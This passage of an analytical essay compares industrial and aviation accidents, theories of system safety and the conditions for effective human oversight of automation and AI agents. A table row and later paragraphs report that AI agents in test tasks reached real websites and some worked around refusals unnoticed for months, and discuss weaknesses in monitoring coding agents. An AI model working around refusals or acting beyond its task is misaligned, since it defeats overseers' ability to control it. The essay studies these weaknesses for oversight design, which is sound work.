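Moray and Inagaki (2000) pointed out that someone who checks a gauge as often as is sensible will still miss some events, so researchers need to establish how often a person should look before concluding that someone looked too little. In the 1992 experiment, a missed malfunction disappeared after ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught only about half of them. Participants had also been told to focus on the other two tasks, so some of those whose automation had constant reliability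 may have been sensibly following instructions.

The reply seems right about laboratory experiments, but the objection seems right about most accident reports. Experimenters can set the reliability of the automation, record where people look and compare groups, whereas an investigator has one crew and knows how the flight ended. Calling the Air Transat pilots complacent because they missed the green memo would be particularly unhelpful, since they were busy investigating the oil readings, the leak's first symptom.

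The same caution applies to "confirmation bias", GPIAA's term for the tendency to accept evidence that fits a belief and question evidence that doesn't. The pilots did look for evidence against their theory when they asked the cabin crew to check for a leak. This was a poor test in the dark, and they had a better one. Their operating procedures required them to add the fuel used to the fuel on board and compare the sum with the amount at departure. At 5:36 the sum would have been more than 7 tons short.

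## What the cases share, where they differ and which theory fits

The Air Transat pilots doubted the figures that would have revealed the leak. In the seven main cases, from Three Mile Island to the AI agents of 2026, outright disbelief was less common. More often, the instruments did not record the decisive fact, or it did not reach the people who needed it.

| Case | Hidden interaction | Loop and its speed | Why the decisive fact stayed unseen | What broke the loop, or would have |
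|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Boiling pushed water into the pressurizer, so a shortage looked like a surplus | The crew cut the inflow because the level was high; minutes to set in, about two hours to uncover the core | Unmeasured: water in the reactor. Disbelieved: core temperatures | Leaving the injection pumps on |
| Air France 447 | Iced speed probes removed the stall protection; the deep stall then silenced the warning | Climbing cost speed, and lower speed needed a steeper angle; about a minute | Undisplayed: angle of attack. Possibly disbelieved: the stall warning | Lowering the nose early |
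| Boeing 737 MAX | One false reading set off MCAS, and the pilots' own trimming reset it | A new nose-down push about every 20 seconds | Undisplayed: the false reading, which no alert identified | Cutout switches, before the stabilizer had moved far |
| Iberian blackout | Damping the oscillations raised the voltage, which tripped plants that were holding it down | 22 seconds from the first large trip to loss of synchronism | Unmeasured by the control room: rooftop solar and the plants' real trip settings | Nothing did; a larger reserve of reactive power probably would have |
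| Amazon outage | A clean-up deleted a plan in use; the recovery then overloaded the lease system | Timeouts refilled a queue for about three hours | Displayed, but the key alarm was hard to find among hundreds | Limiting new work and restarting machines |
| Predictive policing | Patrols affect the data that direct later patrols | Months or years | Unmeasured: crimes that nobody reports or discovers | Random patrols would reveal it; corrected records would weaken it |
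| AI agents | Test tasks reached real websites, and some agents worked around refusals | Seconds or minutes per action | Undisplayed: the evidence sat in logs for about two months | Live monitoring that could stop the agent |

These labels depend on which fact counts as decisive. Three Mile Island could illustrate all three, since the crew also had no display comparing the water's temperature with its boiling point.

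It is also the only one of the seven accidents with clear evidence that operators saw correct readings and rejected them. The Air France pilots may have disbelieved their stall warning, but the recordings don't show whether they did. Police departments had no record of the missing crimes to reject. The Spanish operators had plenty of voltage readings, but once large plants began to trip they had no time to use them. Amazon's engineers correctly diagnosed the problem within 50 minutes but still needed hours to clear the queues.

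The cases also differ in whether the operators were part of the loop. At Three Mile Island and on the three airliners that crashed, the crews' actions sustained or restarted the loop, so they could have stopped it by acting differently. In Spain and at Amazon, machines sustained the loop and people had to interrupt it from outside.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from Three Mile Island. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes a normal accident as one in which several small faults in equipment, design and operation interact, and the result is far worse than their sum. The operators cannot understand what is happening, so they assume it is something familiar and act on that assumption. Perrow thought good training and equipment helped but could never prevent all such accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. He counted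 at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and expected about 16 more in the next five years.

The Amazon outage probably fits his theory best, because the race condition arose from an unforeseen interaction among features meant to improve the system. The Iberian blackout fits too, because several weaknesses combined and none would have caused the collapse alone.

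Normal accident theory fits the 737 MAX and predictive policing poorly. On the 737 MAX, a false reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS, and Boeing could have prevented that by having the system compare two sensors. Predictive policing is loosely coupled, so people have months to intervene, and simple arithmetic is enough to predict its feedback loop.

"Inevitable" also means little without a rate. If each of 100 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in a century is about 63 percent. If engineers cut each plant's risk to a tenth, the chance falls to about 10 percent. An accident is still bound to happen eventually, but the difference matters a lot to people living near the plants.

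Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and one of Perrow's main critics, argues with Dulac and colleagues in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that he should have classified particular designs rather than whole industries. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He rated manufacturing as much less complex and tightly coupled, though refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred an industry's complexity partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

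Leveson and colleagues accept his point that backup equipment adds complexity and can fail together with the equipment it backs up, as when the three speed probes on Air France 447 iced over. But engineers have other ways to make a system safer, such as removing a hazard or loosening the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes.

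That is a strong reply to Perrow's pessimism. Comparing accident rates is a weaker reply, since airliners may be safe partly because people put enormous effort into running a dangerous system well.

### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

Three Mile Island, Perrow's leading example, may not fit his theory. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argues that management failures, especially in communicating information, readily explain the accident. He thinks Perrow's theory applies to relatively few accidents. He also notes that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that the management explanation does this equally well.

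The history of the warnings gives Hopkins considerable support. When a relief valve stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland in August 1974, steam formed in the reactor's pipes and the pressurizer level reading went off the top of its scale, according to an NRC memo. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, wrote a confidential report within two weeks. American reactor operators in general did not receive it until September 1979, six months after the Three Mile Island accident, with the NRC's *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (1979).

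Perrow answers that most warnings look like warnings only afterwards. American plants sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, far more than any operator could remember. Perrow also agreed with a manager at Babcock & Wilcox whose office had delayed the proposal for new instructions after the Davis-Besse incident. The manager insisted that communication had not failed and that the matter simply had low priority.

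This is convincing for most of the 2,000 reports but not for Bert Dunn's memo, which drew on a real event, predicted core damage and proposed a rule to prevent it. Probably few other reports did all three.

Better communication might not have been enough. *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014) discusses a November 1977 reply by Walters, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, to a colleague's warning. Walters thought the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly, given their training. He and the training department assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak. The company's experts therefore had the same mistaken mental model as the operators, and the warning did not correct it.

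Dunn understood the problem by February 1978, so it could be understood before the accident. Hopkins's explanation therefore fits Three Mile Island better. It is harder to test as a general theory, because most large organizations, including those that never have a disaster, probably have warnings in their files that no one acted on.

Air France 447 also shows that poor communication does not fully explain some accidents. The airline had warned its crews about airspeed anomalies seven months before the crash, FlightGlobal reported. Even so, the crews had little practice in dealing with them. Europe's aviation regulator had studied the icing of speed probes and confirmed that the failure was severe, but decided not to require new probes, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

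### High-reliability organizations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick were more optimistic than Perrow. They and their colleagues studied organizations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Weick and colleagues identified five habits of these organizations: they worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from trouble and defer to experience. If the theory is right, organizations with these habits should have fewer accidents even when their systems are complex.

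A few episodes support it. The Lion Air crew that flew on October 28 tested their suspicion about the automatic trim and landed safely. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because one intrusion led it to search for others.

Vigilance would have helped much less in the last 22 seconds before Spain's grid lost synchronism. In predictive policing, it can even strengthen the feedback loop, because officers who search their assigned districts more thoroughly produce more records there.

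Leveson and colleagues object that the researchers selected organizations for their good safety records, so they could not tell whether the habits had produced those records, since organizations with bad records may have had the same habits. The selected organizations also had unusual advantages. Their staff understood the technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Safety rarely conflicted with other goals, because a carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. Amazon, by contrast, changes its software often, and small changes had introduced the race.

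Roberts's definition of high reliability is also very generous, because it includes any organization that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that regulators would shut down almost any organization that did not meet this standard. They add that landing on an aircraft carrier, a favourite example of high reliability, has a relatively high accident rate.

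Under the theory, front-line staff should also be free to use their own judgement. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because aborting a carrier landing is almost always safe. But at a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off from another runway. The crew at Three Mile Island used their own judgement when they overrode the injection pumps, but they lacked the information to do it safely.

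According to the Ohio University review of Perrow's book, complexity requires operators who can act promptly and independently, while tight coupling requires central control. Perrow thought this conflict had no good solution.

### Leveson's control theory

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system has to stay within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Software, operators, managers and regulators all help enforce these limits. Accidents happen when they fail, often because they lack feedback or have a wrong model of the process.

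An accident can happen even when every component works as specified. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

The theory predicts that accidents follow from missing feedback, wrong models or controls that do not work, and all seven cases fit. It also fits the parts that worked as intended but still made things worse, such as the automatic trim on Air France 447 and possibly the load shedding in Spain. Its main practical advantage is that it identifies something to change in each case, such as a missing gauge, a single sensor or a log that nobody reads.

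But the theory may fit too easily. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a limit that nobody enforced. A counterexample would be an accident that happened even though the controllers had an accurate model of the system, good feedback and working controls.

Air France 447 comes closest to a counterexample to Leveson's theory. The crew had a correct stall warning for 54 seconds and, at first, controls that could have ended the stall. The pilots' mental model was very likely wrong, as Leveson could reply, but her theory does not explain why the feedback failed to correct it. Investigators need the research on false alarms and fixation to explain that.

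The 2009 paper also contains little evidence that using the theory reduces accidents. Leveson and colleagues mainly describe analyses of particular systems. In one, a model of a NASA space program indicated that trying to speed up development would improve the schedule by less than 2 percent and make the design much less safe. That is a useful warning for managers, but it is a model's prediction. Testing whether the method works would require comparing accident rates in similar organizations with and without it.

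### What investigators know afterwards

An investigator who knows that a valve stuck open also knows which of a hundred alarms to look at. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) describes the classic experiments on how knowing the outcome affects judgement. Israeli students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff had first told some of them which outcome had supposedly occurred.

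In one group of students, those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. Knowing the outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts seemed important to them. One fact in the description was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. This is a serious problem for accident investigators, who have to decide which readings mattered.

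People could not easily undo the effect. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who did not know it. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher on average than those who did not. Investigators face a similar task when they judge what an operator should have realized.

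Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The bias may therefore be smaller than in Fischhoff's results, at least for events in which readers have no stake.

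Professional experience may not protect investigators from a related bias. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, found that professionals were even more inclined than students to blame a person instead of the situation, and that the professionals were wrongly confident that they were objective.

Hindsight affects claims about what a crew should have noticed much more than it affects some other conclusions. It can easily distort the claim that the Three Mile Island crew should have found the open valve by 5:00. It has much less effect on the findings that the valve light showed the command sent to the valve and that Dunn made his prediction 13 months before the accident.

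### Near misses and recoveries

All seven cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often people's judgements are right. Suppose operators reject 1,000 surprising readings, and 990 of them are false. The accident reports can include only the other ten, so someone who read only those reports would conclude that rejecting a reading is always a mistake.

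A feature that many accidents share may also be common on ordinary days. The control room at Three Mile Island always had dozens of alarms lit, so while they may have contributed to the accident, they cannot by themselves explain why the crew failed that morning.

Successful recoveries help fill this gap. On February 26, 1980, a short circuit at the Crystal River nuclear plant in Florida made about 70 percent of one major set of instruments useless or inaccurate, and also opened the relief valve and kept it open. The operator decided there was too little information to justify stopping the injection and left it running, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10* (1980). The pressurizer filled completely and about 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building, but the NRC judged the decision correct.

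This supports Hopkins, since operators had by then been taught the lesson of Three Mile Island, and also the view that a good rule can make up for poor instruments. It is only one case, however, and Perrow reports that the new instructions proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them, which led to another revision.

To find out how often operators wrongly reject correct readings, researchers would need a record of every surprising reading in a large sample of ordinary operations, including what the operators believed at the time, what they did and whether the reading was correct. To test the high-reliability theory, researchers would have to rate organizations' habits before any accident and include organizations with poor safety records. They would also need the number of flights or operating hours to compare accident rates fairly.

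Near misses are more useful if someone works out how close they came to disaster. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* lists the failures that occurred in the 1977 incident and uses diagrams to trace which further failures could have led to severe core damage. Analysts can combine many such records to estimate which safeguards fail most often.

But a near miss enters the data only if someone notices and reports it, and reports can omit the most important details, as the Lion Air crew's did. Companies that run AI agents have an advantage because their logs include ordinary runs as well as harmful ones. They could count how often agents meet a refusal and how often the agents try to get around it. They could also recheck a random sample of the warnings that human reviewers dismissed, to estimate how often the dismissals were right.

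## What effective human oversight needs

If an AI company rechecked the warnings that its reviewers had dismissed, it would learn how often the reviewers were right, but their job would be as hard as before. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains why such jobs are hard. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at watching for rare events, and automation gives them too little practice to take over well.

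### The tasks that automation leaves

Bainbridge, citing experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to changes, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean. A person also can't check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them, especially if the company installed the computer because people made those decisions badly.

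Taking over is also hard because operators who rarely control a process by hand lose their sense of how much to correct and when. They may overcorrect and set the process swinging, like a controller working from old readings. They also can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault or from their own correction. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to an automated plant in an emergency starts without that preparation.

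Automation can also hide a slowly developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings stay normal until it can no longer compensate. Air Transat 236's computers similarly masked a fuel leak by topping up the leaking wing. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual movements as well as correct them, and to "fail obviously".

Her paper is a short argument from other people's research, and the half-hour limit is too strict. In the later experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people missed many of the automation's failures but still caught some. The general argument has held up well, though, and it suggests that telling people to pay attention will not achieve much. A person can reliably correct an automated system only if four conditions hold:

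1. Something measures the state that matters.
2. The measurement reaches the person in a form they can use.
3. The person has good grounds to believe it.
4. The person has the time and the power to act.

If each of the four conditions held in 90 percent of emergencies, independently of the others, all of them would hold in only about 66 percent. An organization that improves its displays but leaves its operators no time to act may therefore gain very little.

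### Measuring and showing the right state

In July 1979 a task force at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended that reactors have a direct indication of whether relief valves were open. It also recommended a meter showing how far the primary water was from boiling, which the TMI-2 control room had lacked. At Three Mile Island's normal pressure, water at 600°F is nearly 50 degrees below its boiling point, but it reaches that point if the pressure falls to about 1,540 psi.

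The boiling meter still gives an indirect reading, since it depends on a temperature sensor and a pressure sensor. But it does a calculation that the 1979 crew would have had to do themselves while more than 100 alarms went off.

Regulators also had plants rewrite their emergency procedures. The old ones required a crew to work out which accident was happening and then find the matching instructions. The new symptom-based procedures start from conditions such as falling pressure or a shrinking boiling margin, so the crew can protect the core before it knows what has failed. Dunn's rule for the injection pumps was an early example of this approach. The effect of each change is hard to measure because American plants changed their instruments, training and procedures at about the same time.

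The effect of a display is easier to isolate in an experiment. In the 1990s Kim Vicente and colleagues tested two screens for a simulated heating process. Both showed the state of the equipment, such as valve settings, but one also showed physical relationships, such as whether the water and heat entering a tank matched what was leaving it. People did about equally well with both when the process ran normally, but those who could see the relationships were better at diagnosing faults. The process was small and simulated, so the benefit in a full control room may differ.

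A control can also display the state of what it controls. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes switches that a motor moves whenever the automation changes something, so that the switch's position always matches the system's. In another of the paper's examples, a button for connecting a generator to the grid is stiff at first and becomes easier to press as the generator synchronizes with the grid. These designs exist only as early prototypes, and nobody has yet shown that they help. A motorized switch would also repeat the valve light's fault if the motor followed the command instead of the equipment's actual position.

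When software gives advice, the problem is often whether the user can understand it in time. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider a hypothetical AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the recommendation kept changing or took too long to understand, controllers might learn to ignore it or accept it without understanding it. Among other remedies, they suggest monitoring how often users accept the advice. An acceptance rate close to 100 percent could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it, so the organization would also need to know how often the advice was wrong.

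### Fewer alarms

On September 20, 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio killed two employees. Control room operators had let liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, overfill a vessel that normally held only vapour, according to AIHA's *CSB* (2024). When they drained the vessel, the naphtha formed a vapour cloud that ignited. Investigators found that more than 3,700 alarms in the previous 12 hours had overwhelmed and distracted the operators, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *US Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024).

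That is about 308 alarms an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The main American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, treats about six an hour as acceptable for one operator and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. Even if five operators had shared the refinery's alarms equally, each would have faced about ten times the acceptable rate.

The standard reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. Anything else should go into a log or onto an ordinary display. Engineers review each alarm, decide what the operator should do about it and remove any that call for no action. The recommended alarm rates come more from industrial experience than from controlled trials, and the simulated formaldehyde plant provided only modest evidence that sorting alarms reduces errors. But an operator cannot investigate an alarm every 12 seconds, so at BP-Husky's rate most alarms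 will go unread.

### Grounds for belief

A second source gives operators better grounds to believe a surprising reading only if it is independent of the first. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors of the same kind, but a sensor that works on a different principle is usually more useful than another copy. For example, engineers can measure the level of liquid in a tank with a float and by the pressure at the bottom. The display should show both readings and warn the operator when they disagree.

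Carlucci and colleagues point out that a coding agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what it does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it instead of judging the code independently. Because the explanation comes from the same agent as the code, it isn't independent evidence that the code is correct. A company could easily test whether seeing the explanation first affects reviews by hiding it from some reviewers until they have recorded a first opinion.

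Someone not involved in the original diagnosis can also help. In 1984 David Woods analysed how 23 experienced nuclear crews had handled 99 simulated emergencies. The crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions, but none of their mistakes about the plant's state. Only someone from outside the crew corrected those. This is much stronger evidence for fresh reviewers than the single case of Brian Mehler at Three Mile Island.

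It would probably help to show a fresh reviewer the readings before telling them what the crew believes. There may be no time to bring anyone in during a fast emergency, so this suits a slow leak or a transcript review better than a stalled aircraft.

### Time and power to act

If an automated system can do damage at a rate *r*, and a person needs a time *T* to notice, decide and intervene, the damage before the intervention is about *r* × *T*. Suppose a faulty program deletes 60 files a minute and its supervisor needs ten minutes to stop it. It will delete about 600 files. Limiting the program to five deletions a minute would reduce the loss to about 50 files, even if the supervisor reacts no faster.

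AWS applied this idea after its 2025 outage, when it promised to cap how much capacity a load balancer could remove. Such a limit also slows the system when a large change is right. It therefore suits actions that are hard to undo, but would be dangerous on a protective action such as dropping control rods into a reactor.

Some failures develop too fast for people to intervene. Bainbridge thought people could shut down a process by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. She concluded that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. On this view, Spain should never have relied on people to switch on reactors in the last 22 seconds before its grid lost synchronism.

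An operator with plenty of time may still lack the means to act. Chemical Processing's *CSB Video Highlights Need for Remote Isolation at Chemical Facilities* describes three large fires in 2019, two in Texas and one in Philadelphia. The fires lasted from several days to more than a month, partly because workers could not safely reach the valves that would have cut off the fuel. With remotely controlled valves, operators could have cut it off from a safe distance. In May 2026 the American Petroleum Institute strengthened its recommendations on emergency valves, but two federal agencies had not acted on the Chemical Safety Board's request to require companies to evaluate the need for them.

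### Eleven safeguards at Shell Monaca

Companies often rely on written procedures because they are cheaper than new equipment. But procedures can give little protection, as an explosion at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, showed on June 4, 2025. The Chemical Safety Board published its final report on September 16, 2026.

The plant heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene. To clean part of Furnace 5, workers had isolated it by closing two valves in series on the pipe between the furnace and a tower that receives the gas. After the cleaning, a process control engineer who had never done the task before was assigned to begin reopening the pipe. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports that one screen showed three almost identical valves, with names that differed only in the last digit. The engineer opened the wrong one, which left both isolation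 valves open. Flammable gas from the other furnaces flowed back into Furnace 5, where pilot flames were burning, and the furnace exploded about six minutes after the mistaken command.

An estimated 641 pounds of gas had built up, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026). Nobody was hurt, though rescuers had to free a contractor from an elevator beside the furnace. Shell estimated the damage at $95 million.

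Shell had already identified this backflow as a potentially fatal hazard and had 11 controls against it. All 11 were administrative, meaning they depended on people knowing and following Shell's policies. If 11 independent controls each worked only half the time, all of them would fail together about once in 2,000 attempts. The controls probably shared a weakness, because they all failed so early in the plant's life and because one person's mistaken belief that he had selected the right valve could defeat several of them at once.

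Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a small blog's summary of the CSB report, adds details that the other accounts lack. An alarm went off when the wrong valve moved, but its description was nearly the same as the description of the right valve's alarm. The operators were expecting a valve to open, so they acknowledged the alarm and carried on. The blog reports that Shell had already done essentially the same operation successfully 19 times, but that record was weak evidence of safety, as were the 16 airspeed failures that ended safely before Air France 447.

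The company that licensed the furnace design to Shell had supplied engineered controls that could prevent the backflow, but Shell had not set them up for this operation. The CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) recommended that Shell install such a control for every mode of operation and look for other serious hazards "addressed solely with administrative controls". According to Chemical Processing, CSB chairman Steve Owens also stressed that people given critical tasks need experience and an easy-to-understand control system.

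Procedures such as Dunn's rule can still protect against a wrong diagnosis. But the error at Monaca was a slip, and a person who selects the wrong valve by accident thinks he is following the procedure. An interlock, a device that blocks one action until another is safe, would have worked whatever the engineer believed. Bainbridge also noted that procedures cannot cover every situation, so companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to handle what the instructions leave out.

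### Finding hazards in advance

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding dangerous interactions before an accident. Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe and what could cause a controller to give it.

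The acid feed at Woodland Pulp is a small example. The loss is people dying, the hazard is hydrogen sulfide where people can breathe it, and the command is "add acid".

| How a command can be unsafe | The acid feed |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The control adds no acid, and alkaline waste reaches the treatment plant |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The control adds acid to waste containing sulfur while the scrubber fan is off |
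| Given too early or too late | The control responds to waste that passed the acid feed long ago, so the acid mixes with different waste |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The control keeps adding acid after the pool has had enough |

Analysts would then look for the causes of each error. For the last error, they should find the delayed feedback from the probe. The design rules that follow from this analysis should stop the feed if the flow drops below a minimum, the fan is off, or the control has added a set amount of acid without any change at the probe.

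The low-flow rule would probably have prevented much of the gas, but the right rules are easy to choose after an accident. Analysts at the mill in 2025 would have had to know about the pool behind the rise and think of a shutdown that reduced the flow. STPA gives them a reason to ask about delays, but it doesn't guarantee they will think of the right circumstances. They can also extend the diagram upwards to include the regulator, since Leveson counts its oversight of a plant as control too.

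Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA in 2026 to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company. Their diagram has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting directly or indirectly on the company's code. One unsafe command is a stop order that the safety team gives only after the agent has done harm. The order could come late because the warning reached the team late, or because the team recognized the danger at once but needed several approvals before it could act. A better monitor would fix the late warning but not the wait for approvals.

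A comparison of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish found that they describe who can expand the use of a model before an audit, but not who can restrict it or who has the authority to pause or reroute a system. Each company may well have someone with that authority, but outsiders cannot check. The same research also found a slow feedback loop in which an agent writes code and tests, later agents read them as examples, and over months the agents' habits become the standard by which people judge new code.

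Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They also note that they had no data from inside a company, so they could not establish whether any of the hazards occur or rank them by importance. They add that a language model generated the first list of possible causes, which may have affected what they considered. The study is good evidence that STPA can produce sensible questions about AI companies, but it does not establish that using the method makes those companies safer.

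### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

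When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule makes a fresh reviewer a legal requirement, but it will help only if the second person does not simply defer to the first.

The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

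Article 14 covers the four conditions fairly well, particularly the power to act, but it is weaker on belief. The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias does not remove it. The article also addresses only excessive trust, although the Air Transat pilots and Anthropic's reviewers erred by rejecting correct information. It does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch, so a company could satisfy much of it on paper without finding out whether its overseers catch any.

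### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of such algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also do harm, because an agency can point to the human overseer to justify a flawed system and to avoid blame when it fails. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing that the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

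Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", which can describe a person who controls a system or one who is merely kept informed. They say companies benefit from the confusion, and they call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They also point out a legal incentive to add a person, because some rights under Europe's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Adding a person may remove those rights even if that person changes nothing.

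They go too far in arguing that the systems that now make decisions about people contain no real loop, since predictive policing has one. But a police officer who follows the map each day is part of that loop without controlling it, which supports their complaint about the phrase.

Their main evidence that people may not help comes from a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were largest in decision tasks and when the AI alone was better than the person. This is a demanding comparison. If a doctor alone is right 70 percent of the time, an AI 90 percent and the two together 85 percent, the result counts as a loss, although the doctor is 15 points more accurate than when working alone. Average accuracy also matters less for oversight than whether the person catches the few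 errors that would do serious harm.

Green's argument is most convincing when an agency would not dare to use an algorithm without a person to approve its decisions, and less convincing as a case against oversight in general. The October 28 Lion Air crew saved their aircraft, and Amazon's engineers ended an outage that the automation was prolonging. In both cases, people could see the effects of their actions and had a switch that worked.

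### Testing overseers before relying on them

Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this definition, a company could not call its oversight effective just because it had appointed an overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

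Serious harm is rare, so accidents are a poor measure of oversight. An organization can instead plant known faults and count how many its overseers catch. Airports do this by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The test should also count how often overseers interrupt a system that is working properly, because someone who stops everything will catch every fault.

A convincing test of an overseer needs many planted faults. An overseer who catches all 20 faults in a test could still plausibly miss up to about 14 percent of faults in the long run. For the organization to be 95 percent confident that the overseer catches at least 95 percent of faults, the overseer would have to catch 59 planted faults in a row. If the organization planted one fault in every 1,000 cases, to match the rate in normal work, the test would take about 59,000 cases.

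A test of human oversight could plant faults more often, but people watch more closely when faults are common, so the test would overstate how well they detect rare ones. Bainbridge also warned that operators who see too many artificial failures will stop trusting the system. A reasonable compromise is to vary the fault rate and measure how quickly detection falls as faults become rarer.

The test also has to resemble a real failure, unlike Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, which left out the other alerts. A company testing the people who supervise its AI agents should therefore give them the usual number of transcripts and false alarms, without telling them which day the faults will appear.
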